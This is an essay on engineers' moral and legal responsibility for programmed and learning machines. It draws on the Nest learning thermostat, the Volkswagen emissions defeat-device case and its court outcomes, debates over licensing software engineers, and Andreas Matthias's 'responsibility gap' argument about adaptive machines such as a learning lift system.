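# Engineers as gatekeepers of programmable and learning machines, and how far their responsibility extends

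## What engineers answer for when a machine's actions are programmed or learned

Engineering ethics is the study of what engineers owe to the public, their clients and employers, and their profession. Much of it concerns harm. When a bridge falls or a machine injures someone, people ask what the engineer should have done beforehand and what he or she owes now. For a machine, the answer depends partly on how it comes to act as it does.

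If someone breaks a window with a hammer, that person is responsible, and the toolmaker is responsible only if the head flew off. A programmed machine carries out instructions that someone wrote earlier, perhaps years earlier, so the person who starts it may have little idea what it will do. A learning machine's behaviour comes from both its code and its experience. Its engineers wrote the learning procedure but not the particular rules it arrived at, which they may never have seen.

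### One thermostat, three versions

Household thermostats show the difference between programmed and learned actions. The oldest kind holds one temperature until somebody turns the dial. A programmable thermostat follows a schedule that the resident enters, while a learning thermostat builds its own schedule from the resident's manual adjustments. Google's Nest Learning Thermostat can work in all three ways. According to BGR's *The Google Nest Learning Feature Isn't For Everyone*, clearing its schedule turns it into a "dumb" thermostat that holds the last temperature until the owner programs a new schedule or turns learning back on.

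Google's *How manually changing the Nest thermostat schedule affects Auto-Schedule* describes how the thermostat learns. If a resident makes similar adjustments a couple of days in a row, the software matches them and adds an entry to the schedule. It then uses pattern matching to determine whether the entry applies every day, on weekdays or on one day of the week. It uses only temperatures that a person has set at least once.

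Engineers decided that a couple of similar evenings make a habit and that the software would never pick a temperature nobody had chosen, but no engineer decided that a certain bedroom would drop to 16 degrees at eleven at night. Google's *Use Smart Schedule on your Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen)* describes two settings on the newest model. On "Automatic" the thermostat applies what it has learned, and on "Suggestions" it waits for the owner's approval.

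Learning machines also differ in when they stop learning. A trained system learns from data before its maker releases it and then stays the same, so engineers test the version people will use. An adaptive system, such as the Nest thermostat, keeps changing after release in response to its users or surroundings, so tests before release cover only its starting point and its way of learning. A fixed machine, whose programmers wrote its behaviour line by line, does not learn.

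A trained system can still surprise its makers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives the example of software that learns to distinguish wolves from huskies using pictures that show the wolves in snow and the huskies in town. The software may learn to rely on the snow, and then label a wolf in a city street a husky. No engineer wrote that rule, but it did not change, and a tester with the right photographs could have found it. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) calls such systems "under-specified", meaning that they reach a goal without complete instructions for doing so.

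### What "responsible" can mean

Suppose a house guest who likes a cold bedroom turns the heating down late at night, two nights in a row, and then leaves. On the third night the thermostat lowers the temperature by itself, and an elderly parent who lives in the house falls ill from the cold. The thermostat's engineers may be responsible in some senses of the word and not in others. Porter and colleagues take their list of these senses from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

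The most general sense of responsibility is causal. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set. The learning rule, the guest's two adjustments, the frost outside and the parent's frailty were together enough to bring about the illness, but would not have been if any one had been missing, so each is a cause. That makes the engineers a cause of the illness, but the frost is a cause in the same sense, so causation alone cannot settle much about what the engineers answer for.

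A duty by role is different, because it comes with the job and exists before anything has gone wrong. Philosophers call it forward-looking. The engineers of a thermostat ought to think about frail people on cold nights whether or not anybody ever falls ill. Don Gotterbarn, a computer ethicist whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, calls this "positive responsibility" and complains that programmers tend to think only about who will get the blame. In his example, a programmer wrote software to move an X-ray device up and down a pole but never considered that a patient might be in the way. A technician later set the device to tabletop height, not realising that a patient was still underneath, and it crushed the patient. The programmer may have had no further legal duty, but on Gotterbarn's view, thinking about who might be under the device was part of the work.

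The backward-looking senses of responsibility apply after harm has happened. Porter and colleagues distinguish having to explain from being to blame, which everyday speech treats as the same. If a person caused something by a free choice and could reasonably have foreseen the result, others may fairly ask for reasons. Blame also requires that the person fell short of a duty or an ordinary standard of care. An engineer can owe the family an explanation of why two nights counted as a habit, and that explanation may show that the engineer was not to blame.

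Liability is the legal obligation to pay for harm. In English-speaking legal systems it usually rests on negligence, which requires that the maker owed the injured person a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the duty covered that kind of harm. Other forms of liability don't require the maker to have been careless. Under strict product liability, a maker may have to pay for harm caused by a defect in its product, and an employer may have to pay for a wrong that an employee committed. A company can therefore owe money for a harm even when none of its engineers deserves blame.

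The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued in the 1990s that compensating the victim should not settle who is responsible. Liability is a search for someone to pay that compensation, and once that person is found, nobody else has to answer for the harm. Accountability, in her sense, covers everyone connected with the outcome, and she valued it because people who expect to answer for a system build it more carefully. She also noticed that software companies often claimed ownership of their programs in the same licence agreements in which they disclaimed responsibility for how well the programs worked.

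### Control and knowledge

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually hold that people are to blame for an action only if they had enough control over it and knew enough about what they were doing. In the entry's example, John presses a button on a wall, which starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, it seems wrong to blame him. But if he works at the gym and threw away the operating booklet unread, or ignored a sign above the button that warned about the treadmill, most philosophers would hold that his ignorance is his own fault and does not excuse him, or at least not completely.

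Philosophers disagree about how much John must have foreseen to be responsible. Some require him to have believed that an event of exactly this kind might follow, while others require only that he believed someone might get hurt. The difference matters much more for learning machines than it does in the gym. The thermostat's engineers could not have foreseen that this parent would fall ill on this night, but they could easily have foreseen that a machine that copies two nights' habits will sometimes copy the wrong ones. On the strict view, the makers of learning machines have an excuse for most of what those machines do. The looser view seems closer to how engineers are judged elsewhere, since people do not excuse the designer of a weak bridge for failing to predict which lorry would bring it down.

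The philosopher Michael Zimmerman is more sceptical. He argues that John's ignorance counts against him only if it results from something he did earlier, such as throwing away the booklet, and that he is to blame for that act only if he was aware at the time that it was wrong. If he was not, we must look for a still earlier act, and the search may never end. For engineers, this would mean that a team that skipped a safety test without a thought might escape the blame that a team with a bad conscience would bear. Critics find this hard to accept, because people could then protect themselves from blame simply by not thinking about what they were doing.

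Ignorance also becomes a weaker excuse as the risks of a technology become better known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer who released a computer worm, code that copies itself, when worms were fairly new. The worm spread much faster than he had expected. People can argue about whether he was negligent, but a programmer who did the same today would get no sympathy.

Control over a complicated machine is hard to assign because so many people have a hand in it. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine for cancer patients, massively overdosed six people over two years in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Contributing causes included software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and weak follow-up of accident reports. One operator had grown used to cryptic error messages, most of them unrelated to patient safety, and tended to ignore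 them. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame any single person.

When blame is hard to assign, it tends to fall on the person closest to the accident. Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Porter and colleagues give the example of the Uber test vehicle that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver was negligent, but she alone bore criminal liability, despite well-documented engineering failures.

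People can also exercise control well before the harm occurs. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but he chose to keep drinking. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven use this case to argue that people should be able to trace what a machine does back to human decisions, and that designers should ensure at least one person understands the system well enough to answer for it. Learning software makes that demand harder to meet, and some philosophers think it leaves a "responsibility gap", a harm for which no person can justly be held responsible.

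### The duty to stop a machine and the power to do so

A gatekeeper is a person or body with both the duty and the power to stop a machine, or one of its behaviours, from reaching the public. People often have one without the other. For example, a tester may have to report faults but be unable to delay a release, while the sales director who could cancel it has no responsibility for safety.

ASEE Prism's *Training Watchdog Engineers* (2021) argues that as technology grows too complex for lay people to understand or opt out of, they come to rely on engineers as "vigilant watchdogs". It warns that engineers may not take the task seriously, know how to intervene or be willing to. Their right to intervene is also open to question. *The Moral Responsibility of Engineers*, a text from a handbook on the philosophy of technology, sets the limits of that responsibility by asking about engineers' knowledge,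 freedom to act and legitimacy. Nobody elected them, and an employer may fairly ask why an engineer's judgment should prevail over that of the company, or of customers who want the product.

The code of ethics of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) in the United States begins by requiring engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". The code of IEEE, the international society of electrical and electronics engineers, uses the same words and adds a duty to disclose dangers promptly. But the NSPE code also requires engineers to act for each employer or client as "faithful agents or trustees". If an employer overrules an engineer in a way that endangers life or property, the engineer must notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority. If a client insists on plans that do not meet engineering standards, the engineer must refuse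 to sign or seal them, notify the authorities and withdraw.

These duties require engineers to speak up and to refuse to take part. Doing so can stop the project only where the law demands a licensed engineer's seal, and even then the client may find another engineer.

The double loyalty goes back to the nineteenth century, when some engineers practised independently and others were technical employees of large firms that fought to keep control of them. The early American societies divided along the same line, with civil and electrical engineers seeing themselves more as members of a learned profession and mining engineers almost entirely as employees. A series of bridge disasters followed, including Ashtabula in 1876, the Tay in 1879 and Quebec in 1907. The electrical engineers adopted a code of ethics in 1912 and the civil and mechanical engineers in 1914, but the mining engineers never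 adopted one.

The disasters also strengthened a movement for licensing, but American states have generally required a licence only of engineers who offer their services to the public. Engineers on a manufacturer's staff mostly don't need one, so the designer of a thermostat typically can't block a design by withholding a professional seal. Porter and colleagues hold that nobody should give an engineer a task, such as delivering on time, that conflicts with the duty to make the product acceptably safe. This rule is sensible, though many engineering jobs presumably break it.

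Professional bodies have begun to address learning software in their codes of conduct. According to *Communications of the ACM*, the task force that revised the Association for Computing Machinery's code was responding to concern about algorithms that emerge from machine learning and not directly from their designers. The revised code, ACM (2018), calls for "extraordinary care" over the risks of such systems. ICE (2026), the code of Britain's Institution of Civil Engineers, states that accountability "cannot be delegated" to artificial intelligence, though this mainly concerns the tools that engineers use in their own work. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Statement of ethical principles for the engineering profession* (2026) includes a new principle on the future of technology, which covers autonomous machines, and acknowledges that some ethical issues are beyond individual engineers.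 Experiments can test whether any of this wording changes what engineers decide.

### Who decides, who answers, for how long and at whose risk

The thermostat raises the same questions as more dangerous machines. On the "Suggestions" setting, the owner decides on each change. On "Automatic", the engineers have made the general decisions in advance, and the household fills in the details, perhaps without noticing. Who answers for the result is a separate question, and it has to be asked for each sense of "answer for". For example, even if the maker pays the parent's hospital bill, somebody in the company still owes the family an explanation.

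When a company stops supporting a learning machine, it raises the question of how long engineers remain responsible for it. On October 25, 2025, Google ended support for its first two generations of learning thermostat, which date from 2011 to 2014. In *End of support for Nest Learning Thermostats (1st & 2nd gen)*, Google told owners that the devices would be removed from its apps and lose their connected features. The British consumer organisation Which? reported that they would also get no more software or security updates, because Google found the early hardware increasingly hard to update. Boing Boing's *Google disconnects early Nest Thermostats from app* quotes the notice as saying that Nest Protect smoke alarms would disconnect from the thermostat and that the emergency shut-off would no longer run.

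Many of these thermostats still work. The Royal Academy of Engineering wants engineers to manage technology through its whole life, including decommissioning, and Google did email owners an offer. It is less clear who would be responsible if a smoke alarm later went off and the heating stayed on.

Testing also poses a risk, because the maker of an adaptive machine cannot do most of it before sale, as the maker of a fixed machine can. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, the code of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) requires its makers to reassess them often as the system evolves in use, or else not deploy it. Makers who choose to reassess are still testing the machine on their customers. An owner who bought the thermostat because it learns may think this is fair, but it is harder to justify to the parent in the cold bedroom, who never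 agreed to it.

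## Volkswagen's emissions software and the attempt to license software engineers

People wrote the rules and set the numbers in the software of Volkswagen's diesel cars, so nobody at the company can claim that the software learned its behaviour by itself. Between 2009 and 2015, the Volkswagen group sold about 585,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised an official emissions test and kept the exhaust clean during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases. Such a mechanism is a "defeat device" under American law, which forbids the sale of cars that have one.

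Much of what the public knows about the engineers' part comes from the statement of facts that Volkswagen accepted as true in its January 2017 plea agreement with the US Department of Justice. The statement identifies managers only by letter. All of them ranked below the company's top management board, so the statement is better evidence of what engineers and their supervisors did than of what the board knew.

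### How the software recognised a test

Regulators test a car on a chassis dynamometer, a fixture that holds it in place while its wheels turn. A driver follows a published schedule of speeds, so every maker faces the same test. The main American schedule imitates a city drive with frequent stops and covers 17.77 kilometres in 1,877 seconds. Anyone with the schedule can work out how far the car will have travelled at any moment in the test.

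Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It*, examined the program in the engine control unit, the small computer that governs fuel injection and much of the exhaust treatment. They used copies of the program and the supplier's technical documents, which car-tuning enthusiasts trade online. In Volkswagen's cars it worked like this:

1. When the engine starts, the program checks the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil. If all of them lie within very wide limits (the temperatures may be anything from −50 to 140 °C), it sets a variable called the "acoustic condition" to 1, which means test mode.
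2. Once the car is moving, the program tracks time and distance. For each test schedule it holds two curves, which give the longest and shortest distances that a car following the schedule could have covered by then.
3. If the car's distance falls outside the two curves even once, the program rules out that schedule for good.
4. When it has ruled out every schedule, it sets the variable to 0 and the engine changes to road mode.

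A car on a dynamometer always stays within at least one of the curves, but a car that sits in a traffic jam and then joins a motorway soon strays outside all of them. The program treated every drive as a possible test until that happened. Mistaking a road drive for a test was safer for Volkswagen than the reverse, because a clean engine on the road would attract no attention but a dirty one in the laboratory would.

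The earliest version that Contag and colleagues studied had no curves. A version from 2009 had seven pairs of curves, and later ones had ten. Some of the later pairs were very loose, including one that fitted ten different schedules, and for these the program also checked the steering wheel. Nobody steers on a dynamometer, so if the wheel stayed more than 20 degrees off centre for a second, the program ruled out a test.

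The acoustic condition could change the fuel injection and how much exhaust gas the engine recirculated. Recirculating more exhaust reduces nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which clogs the particulate filter. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general that Contag and colleagues cite, the filter would last only 50,000 miles in normal use, while the rules required 120,000. Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, had a different reason to cheat with its larger engines. In road mode, the engines used less AdBlue, a urea solution that removes nitrogen oxides, so Audi could fit a smaller tank and leave more room for luggage.

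Other makers have used simpler tricks. In the early 1990s General Motors sold Cadillacs that ran on a richer fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on, which it never was during official tests. The company paid an $11 million fine. Contag and colleagues also found that a Fiat 500X cleaned one of its catalysts less often once the engine had run for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, about as long as a standard test. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesels could detect a test.

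Several companies worked on Volkswagen's software. Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that Bosch, which made the control unit, wrote the code, and that Volkswagen switched it on. Carmakers adapt such a unit by setting its constants, including the curves. IAV, a Berlin engineering firm half owned by Volkswagen, helped with the design. This division of labour makes it harder to say who did what. Still, somebody had to enter the curves, and I can think of no innocent use for curves that follow an official test so closely.

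### Who asked for it and who objected

In 2006 Volkswagen was designing a diesel engine for the American market, a project it called US'07. Three supervisors realised that their engineers could not build an engine that both met the stricter limits due in 2007 and attracted enough buyers. Engineers under them borrowed the idea of a two-mode program from Audi. On May 17, 2006, one engineer warned colleagues by email that the function was pure "cycle-beating", the trade's term for cheating on a test, and that in this form it could "absolutely not be used for US'07".

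That autumn, lower-level engineers, backed by their supervisors, took their objections to the head of engine development. At a meeting around November, they explained what the software was for and how it worked. The head of engine development decided to go ahead with it and told those present, in substance, not to get caught.

According to IAV's own later plea agreement with the US Department of Justice, a Volkswagen employee asked an IAV engineer in November 2006 to help design the software. The engineer agreed, and on about November 10 an IAV employee wrote up the change. In February 2007 engineers from the two companies spent two days discussing whether they could meet the limits honestly. By 2008 at the latest, an IAV manager knew the purpose of the software, told his staff to carry on and had Volkswagen's requests about it sent through him.

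Volkswagen's engineers were still arguing about the project in October 2007, when a new head of engine development chaired a heated meeting. He let the project proceed, although he knew the cars could pass the American tests only with the defeat device.

In 2012, parts began to fail in customers' cars. Engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put too much stress on the exhaust system. Even a program with fixed rules could surprise its makers, though they could work out the likely cause and rewrite it. That July, the engineers explained the problem to two senior supervisors, one of them responsible for quality and product safety. Both told the engineers to destroy the document they had used to explain it.

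The engineers then changed the software so that the car started each drive in road mode and switched to test mode only when the program detected a test. They used the steering-wheel check to make detection more reliable. Some employees objected again and asked a senior supervisor to decide whether to use it, and he approved it in April 2013. Volkswagen put the new function into new cars and added it to older ones during maintenance, telling customers and regulators that the update was an improvement.

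Each time, the objectors took the matter to someone with the power to stop the software, and that person approved it. Most companies want a worried employee to ask a superior to decide, but this works badly when the superior is the person who most needs the product to succeed. In the statement of facts, no objection reached a regulator until 2015. The American code of ethics under which an overruled engineer should notify the authorities did not bind engineers in Wolfsburg, and a German employee who followed it would have been challenging the country's largest carmaker alone.

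Unlike the engineers, the regulators could block sales of the cars, because Volkswagen needed their certificate to sell in the United States, but they did not know about the software. They began to find out in 2014, when West Virginia University researchers tested three cars on the road and found emissions of up to about 40 times the limit in two of them. For more than a year, Volkswagen's staff gave California's regulator false explanations. On August 18, 2015, supervisors approved a script for concealing the software at a meeting the next day. At the meeting, one employee disobeyed and told the officials that the cars treated their exhaust differently on a dynamometer than on the road.

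### What the courts decided

James Liang, who worked in diesel development at Wolfsburg from 1983 until 2008, admitted helping to make the defeat device work. In August 2017 a federal judge in Detroit sentenced him to more than the three years in prison that prosecutors had requested. Oliver Schmidt, who had managed Volkswagen's dealings with American regulators, received a much longer sentence that December.

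The regional court in Braunschweig, Germany, convicted four former Volkswagen managers of fraud on May 26, 2025, after 175 days of hearings over almost four years. Connor (2025), in *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal*, reports that the defence had asked for three acquittals and a warning.

| Defendant | Court and year | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| James Liang, engineer | Detroit, 2017 | 40 months in prison and a $200,000 fine |
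| Oliver Schmidt, compliance manager | Detroit, 2017 | 7 years in prison and a $400,000 fine |
| Former head of diesel engine development | Braunschweig, 2025 | 4 years 6 months in prison |
| Former head of drive electronics | Braunschweig, 2025 | 2 years 7 months in prison |
| Former department head | Braunschweig, 2025 | 1 year 10 months, suspended |
| Former head of development for the Volkswagen brand | Braunschweig, 2025 | 1 year 3 months, suspended |

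The German sentences are not final. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *VW-Dieselskandal*, published in November 2026, reports that an appeal is pending, and all four defendants are legally presumed innocent until it ends.

*Ex-Volkswagen Execs Sentenced for Dieselgate Fraud in Germany* (Goytia, 2025) names the former head of engine development as Jens Hadler. According to Automotive Fleet, he held that post from May 2007 to March 2011. Those dates match the tenure of the supervisor who let the project proceed after the heated meeting of October 2007, so the heaviest German sentence seems to have gone to a manager who overruled objectors.

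According to dpa-AFX's *Urteil zur Dieselaffäre* (2025), the department head was the first Volkswagen employee to admit the fraud to American authorities, so he is presumably the man who departed from the script. Yet his suspended sentence was seven months longer than that of the highest-ranking defendant. The court held each man guilty of fraud from the time he knew about the software, so a late confession may reduce the punishment but does not remove guilt for the years of silence.

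The presiding judge, Christian Schütz, said the four did not bear the responsibility alone. He said many people had developed the engines within a very hierarchical system, and some who played key roles were not facing charges. He also accused witnesses of deliberately giving false or vague evidence, partly because they had been involved themselves. The defendants called themselves scapegoats. Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive at the time, denies any responsibility, and the court has provisionally discontinued his case because he is not fit to stand trial.

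More trials are under way. Rhein-Zeitung's *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess* (2026) reported on November 24, 2026, on the fifth in Braunschweig, which has six defendants and hearings planned until the end of 2028. Prosecutors accuse the defendants in these trials of helping to develop the device or of failing to intervene against its further development. The second accusation, which treats failing to stop the software as a wrong in itself, fits a manager who could have cancelled the project much better than an engineer who could only complain about it.

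Moral responsibility is fairly easy to assign. The people who built and approved the software knew what it did, and they could foresee the pollution because it was part of the design. Proving in court what each of them knew, and when, has taken more than a decade. An engineer could refuse to work on the program, at some risk to his career, but could not keep the cars off the market, because a colleague or a contractor could finish the job. That did not excuse Liang, and I don't think it should have.

 

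### A licence to withhold approval

One proposed remedy is to extend the legal requirement for a licensed engineer's seal to certain software. An employer could dismiss an engineer who refused to seal a product, but would then need to find another engineer willing to risk their licence by sealing it.

A signature alone would not have been enough at Volkswagen, because every application for an American certificate already carried a statement signed by a company representative. The statement affirmed, among other things, that the company had tested the cars "in accordance with good engineering practice". The signer answered to the company, while a licensed engineer would also answer to a state board that could end the engineer's career. The engineer could cite that risk when a manager pressed for approval.

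Texas recognised software engineering as a licensed branch of engineering in 1998. In April 2013 the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, which sets the licensing examinations for the American states, offered its first examination in software engineering so that states could license people whose software affects public health, safety and welfare. Only 81 candidates took it in its first five sittings. In 2018 the council announced that it would drop the examination for lack of candidates, and it held the last one in April 2019.

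Few candidates sat the examination because the entry requirements were demanding and the licence gained them little. They normally needed an engineering degree, a pass in an earlier examination in general engineering and about four years of experience. The states' exemption for engineers on a manufacturer's staff meant that hardly any software employer had to hire a licence holder. Because the licence was voluntary and gave its holders almost no power, the low numbers are not evidence of whether a compulsory seal would make software safer.

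David Parnas, a computer scientist who trained as an electrical engineer, was among the best-known supporters of licensing. He argued that software engineering should be a branch of engineering like the others, with its own accredited degrees and licences. The public cannot judge an engineer's competence, and software increasingly does work that licensed engineers once did with other materials. Parnas saw little sense in regulating the design of bridges but not the design of programs on which lives depend.

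Parnas also believed that engineers have duties to the public even without a licence. In 1985 he resigned from a panel advising the Pentagon on software for the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against nuclear missiles. He believed that nobody could ever trust the software, because it would have to work the first time and nobody could test it under realistic conditions. Some colleagues agreed with him about the software but thought the money would support useful research. Parnas replied that professionals are responsible for their own actions, cannot leave the decision to an authority, and must make sure they are solving the real problem and not just pleasing a supervisor. His resignation attracted much attention, but the programme continued for years.

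The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) opposed licensing software engineers in 1999 because its council considered it premature and thought it would do little for the quality and reliability of software. A task force led by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who had studied the Therac-25 accidents, then considered licensing for safety-critical software and reached a similar view. The general engineering examination covered subjects that most software developers had never studied, and the field had no agreed body of knowledge whose mastery would ensure safe software, so a licence might reassure the public without good reason.

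The ACM had the better argument about competence, but Volkswagen's engineers were not incompetent. The one who wrote the email in May 2006 understood the software and needed the authority to stop it. Parnas's side has the stronger argument about authority, provided that the law requires the seal and the board protects engineers who withhold it. Even then, Volkswagen could have looked for a licensed engineer more willing to approve the software, and the statement of facts suggests that it might have found one.

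Learning software makes the seal harder to justify. An engineer can read a fixed program, or at least check its curves against the official tests. To seal a trained system, the engineer would have to vouch for rules that nobody wrote and, if the system keeps adapting, for rules that do not exist yet. A seal could still cover the testing, the limits on what the system may learn and the means of switching it off. Some AI companies have let in outside assessors, who do not depend on the product's success the way its engineers do.

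### What AI practitioners think they can stop

For *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners* (2020), Will Orr and Jenny Davis interviewed 21 AI practitioners in Australia. The practitioners accepted some responsibility but attributed the rest to other people and to the technology. They said that lawmakers and employers set the terms of the work, users decide what to do with the product, and the system itself may develop in ways its makers do not control. They saw themselves as go-betweens with technical expertise but limited authority.

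Volkswagen's engineers could not give the last of those reasons, because their program did what they had told it to do. The reason is fair for some learning systems, but it can also become a convenient excuse, since the people who choose the training data and decide when to stop testing have a good deal of control over what a system may turn into.

*Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023), by David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus, examines how the division of labour affects people's sense of responsibility. It draws on interviews with 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects. Guidelines on responsible AI typically ask engineers to consider how their system might cause harm, but many of those interviewed thought this was outside their job, their abilities or their power. Someone who builds a general-purpose component may not know what others will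 use it for, and someone who builds the final product may not know how the component works. Each can therefore sincerely believe that responsibility lies with someone earlier or later in the chain.

Volkswagen's software also passed through several companies, but the people at IAV knew what it was for. Widder and Nafus describe a harder case, in which each engineer may know too little to object. They recommend that engineers begin with the relationships they have, such as those with the people who supply their components or use their work, rather than try to answer for a whole system they cannot see.

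Other engineers see a problem but cannot fix it. In *It's about power* (2023), Widder and three colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21 about their ethical concerns, which ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist. Some did not press a concern because they feared losing their job, or a visa that depended on it, or because of their employers' incentives. Even fairly powerful engineers often failed to get their way. OpenAI's testers likewise failed to get their way over a ChatGPT update in April 2025.

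These groups are small, and people have reasons to understate their own responsibility. But both the interviews and the Volkswagen record suggest that training engineers to notice ethical problems will not help much if they already notice them and nobody has to listen. Widder and his colleagues conclude that engineers need more power and are more likely to get it together than alone.

### Refusing together

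A company can replace one engineer who refuses more easily than it can replace hundreds. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. The protest led Google not to renew the contract, but the Pentagon turned to other suppliers.

Collective pressure can also work against a gatekeeper. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, which had a legal duty to the organisation's charitable mission, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within days. Whether or not the board had acted wisely, the staff overruled the only body inside the company with the formal power to remove its leader. Employees are also unelected and have interests of their own, including shares in the company.

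On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. A request to a government suits this problem better than a refusal to work, because a strike at one company would have left its competitors free to continue. But like the Volkswagen engineers who took their objections to their superiors in 2006, the signers were asking someone else to decide, although they did so publicly and in large numbers.

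## An adaptive lift and the argument that nobody is responsible

Somebody at Volkswagen had to enter the curves that a diesel car used to recognise an emissions test. But in 2004 Andreas Matthias, a programmer turned philosopher, wrote about machines whose rules nobody enters. One is a lift system in an office tower that learns the building's traffic patterns and keeps adjusting itself to shorten waiting times. One day it leaves an important executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, at considerable cost. Another is a robot dog that learns to save its battery by galloping, and runs into a small child and injures him while galloping around a flat.

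Both machines were close to real products. Lift makers already sold controllers that learned, and Sony had sold its robot dog AIBO since 1999. Researchers had taught some AIBOs new ways of walking, in some cases after modifying them. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias argued that it may be unjust to hold anybody responsible for what such machines do. John Danaher, a lecturer at the University of Galway, has called the paper "an obscure article in an obscure journal", according to The Irish Times' *Things happen every day for which no one is held responsible* (2023). But philosophers have since modelled other "gaps" on it, in retribution, achievement, meaningfulness and authorship, according to FAU's *Beyond Responsibility*, the announcement of a workshop in Erlangen in April 2026.

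### The argument step by step

Matthias begins with ordinary machines, where people hold the operator responsible for the results if the machine works as its manual describes, and the maker responsible if it doesn't. He thinks this is fair because the operator can control the machine by knowing from the manual what it will do. Even a candle has an unwritten manual of this kind. Someone who burns down the house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible.

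Sometimes nobody is responsible. Matthias imagines a NASA technician steering a vehicle on Mars by radio, with a 20-minute delay and a sandstorm blocking the view. If the vehicle falls into a hole, people don't blame the technician, and society bears the loss. Now suppose that the vehicle steers itself, has learned on Mars which kinds of ground are easy to cross, and falls into a hole. The technician gave no command that led to the fall, and the programmer can say that the software was sound and that the machine acted on experience it gathered after landing.

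Set out in numbered steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. It is just to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if that person had enough control over it. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
2. Some machines change their own rules while they work, in response to their surroundings.
3. Neither the maker nor the operator can predict what such a machine will do in a particular situation, and often neither can supervise it closely enough to step in.
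4. So nobody has enough control over some of what these machines do.
5. So it is unjust to hold anybody responsible for those actions.
6. Society will not give these machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.
7. So society faces a responsibility gap, which its traditional ways of assigning responsibility cannot close.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject step 1, 3 or 6, since step 2 is a plain fact and the other steps follow. Step 6 is doubtful for Matthias's examples of the lift and the robot dog. An office tower could manage with ordinary lifts and somewhat longer waits, and no household needs a robot dog that gallops. Where a learning machine is only a convenience, its maker can decide not to sell it. Matthias may be right, though, that fixed programs cannot handle planetary exploration, traffic control and medical diagnosis.

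Matthias treats moral responsibility and legal liability together for most of the paper. His argument is weaker for liability, because liability does not always depend on control. The European product liability law that applies from December 2026 is an example. Most of his critics focus on moral responsibility.

### How the programmer loses control

Matthias supports the third step by describing how the programmer's job has changed. In traditional programming, a person writes every statement. Anyone who knows the language can read the program, find an error and correct it, so every error is the programmer's.

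Programmers first lose a small amount of control with expert systems, such as programs that diagnose engine faults. The programmer writes facts and rules, and the software searches them for conclusions. The programmer no longer decides the order of the steps but can still read and change each rule.

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections of different strengths. Its trainers show it examples, and the training procedure gradually adjusts the strengths until the network gives the right outputs. What it has learned is spread across a large table of numbers, not written as rules that people can read. So to find out what the network can do, people must give it test cases and observe the results, much as they would examine a student.

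Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a score. When it continues after release, such tests become less reliable because the network may change within days of being tested.

Genetic programming goes further by breeding programs. The software starts with many random candidates, discards the ones that do badly and recombines the rest. In a simpler version, which breeds solutions instead of programs, the designer still chooses the symbols that make up a solution, such as "left" and "right" for a route through a maze. Matthias argues that the designer loses even this control when the result is itself a program. If a machine acts far from its maker, as software that roams the internet does, the maker may also not hear of a fault until long afterwards.

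Matthias concludes that programmers have become creators of "software organisms" and have passed part of their control to the machine's surroundings, including its users. Microsoft's 2016 chatbot Tay, which learned from the public, is a later example.

He is right that programmers have lost control over details. When Volkswagen's cars unexpectedly stayed in test mode on the road in 2012, engineers could work out the likely cause and rewrite the program. The maker of a learning lift has no such program text to consult. But the lift's designers still choose the score it is built to improve, the actions it can take, how fast it learns and whether it keeps learning after installation. These choices affect every trip but don't fully determine any of them.

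### Why trial and error requires errors

Suppose a lift system must choose where an idle lift should wait. For each floor, it estimates how long passengers will wait if it parks a lift there, and it corrects the estimate after each attempt. From these attempts, it has learned that the lobby is best. Then, in an example from Matthias, a week-long conference opens on the 34th floor of a tower with ninety floors and sixteen lifts.

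If the system always follows its best estimate, it will keep parking idle lifts in the lobby and never detect that the 34th floor has become a better place for them. It has to try options that look worse, which is called exploration. Some of these trials find a better place, but most only make somebody wait longer. When the conference ends, the system makes a different kind of mistake, sending lifts to the empty floor until new data corrects its estimate.

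The designer could gradually reduce exploration until it stops. This would work well in a building whose traffic never changed, and Matthias accepts that mathematicians may be able to prove that such a system will eventually reach the shortest average wait. But the proof would cover the long run and allow for errors along the way. Traffic in a real building changes, and a lift that has stopped exploring keeps using the strategy it had learned by then. Matthias therefore regards errors in reinforcement learning as a feature of the system rather than a flaw in the product.

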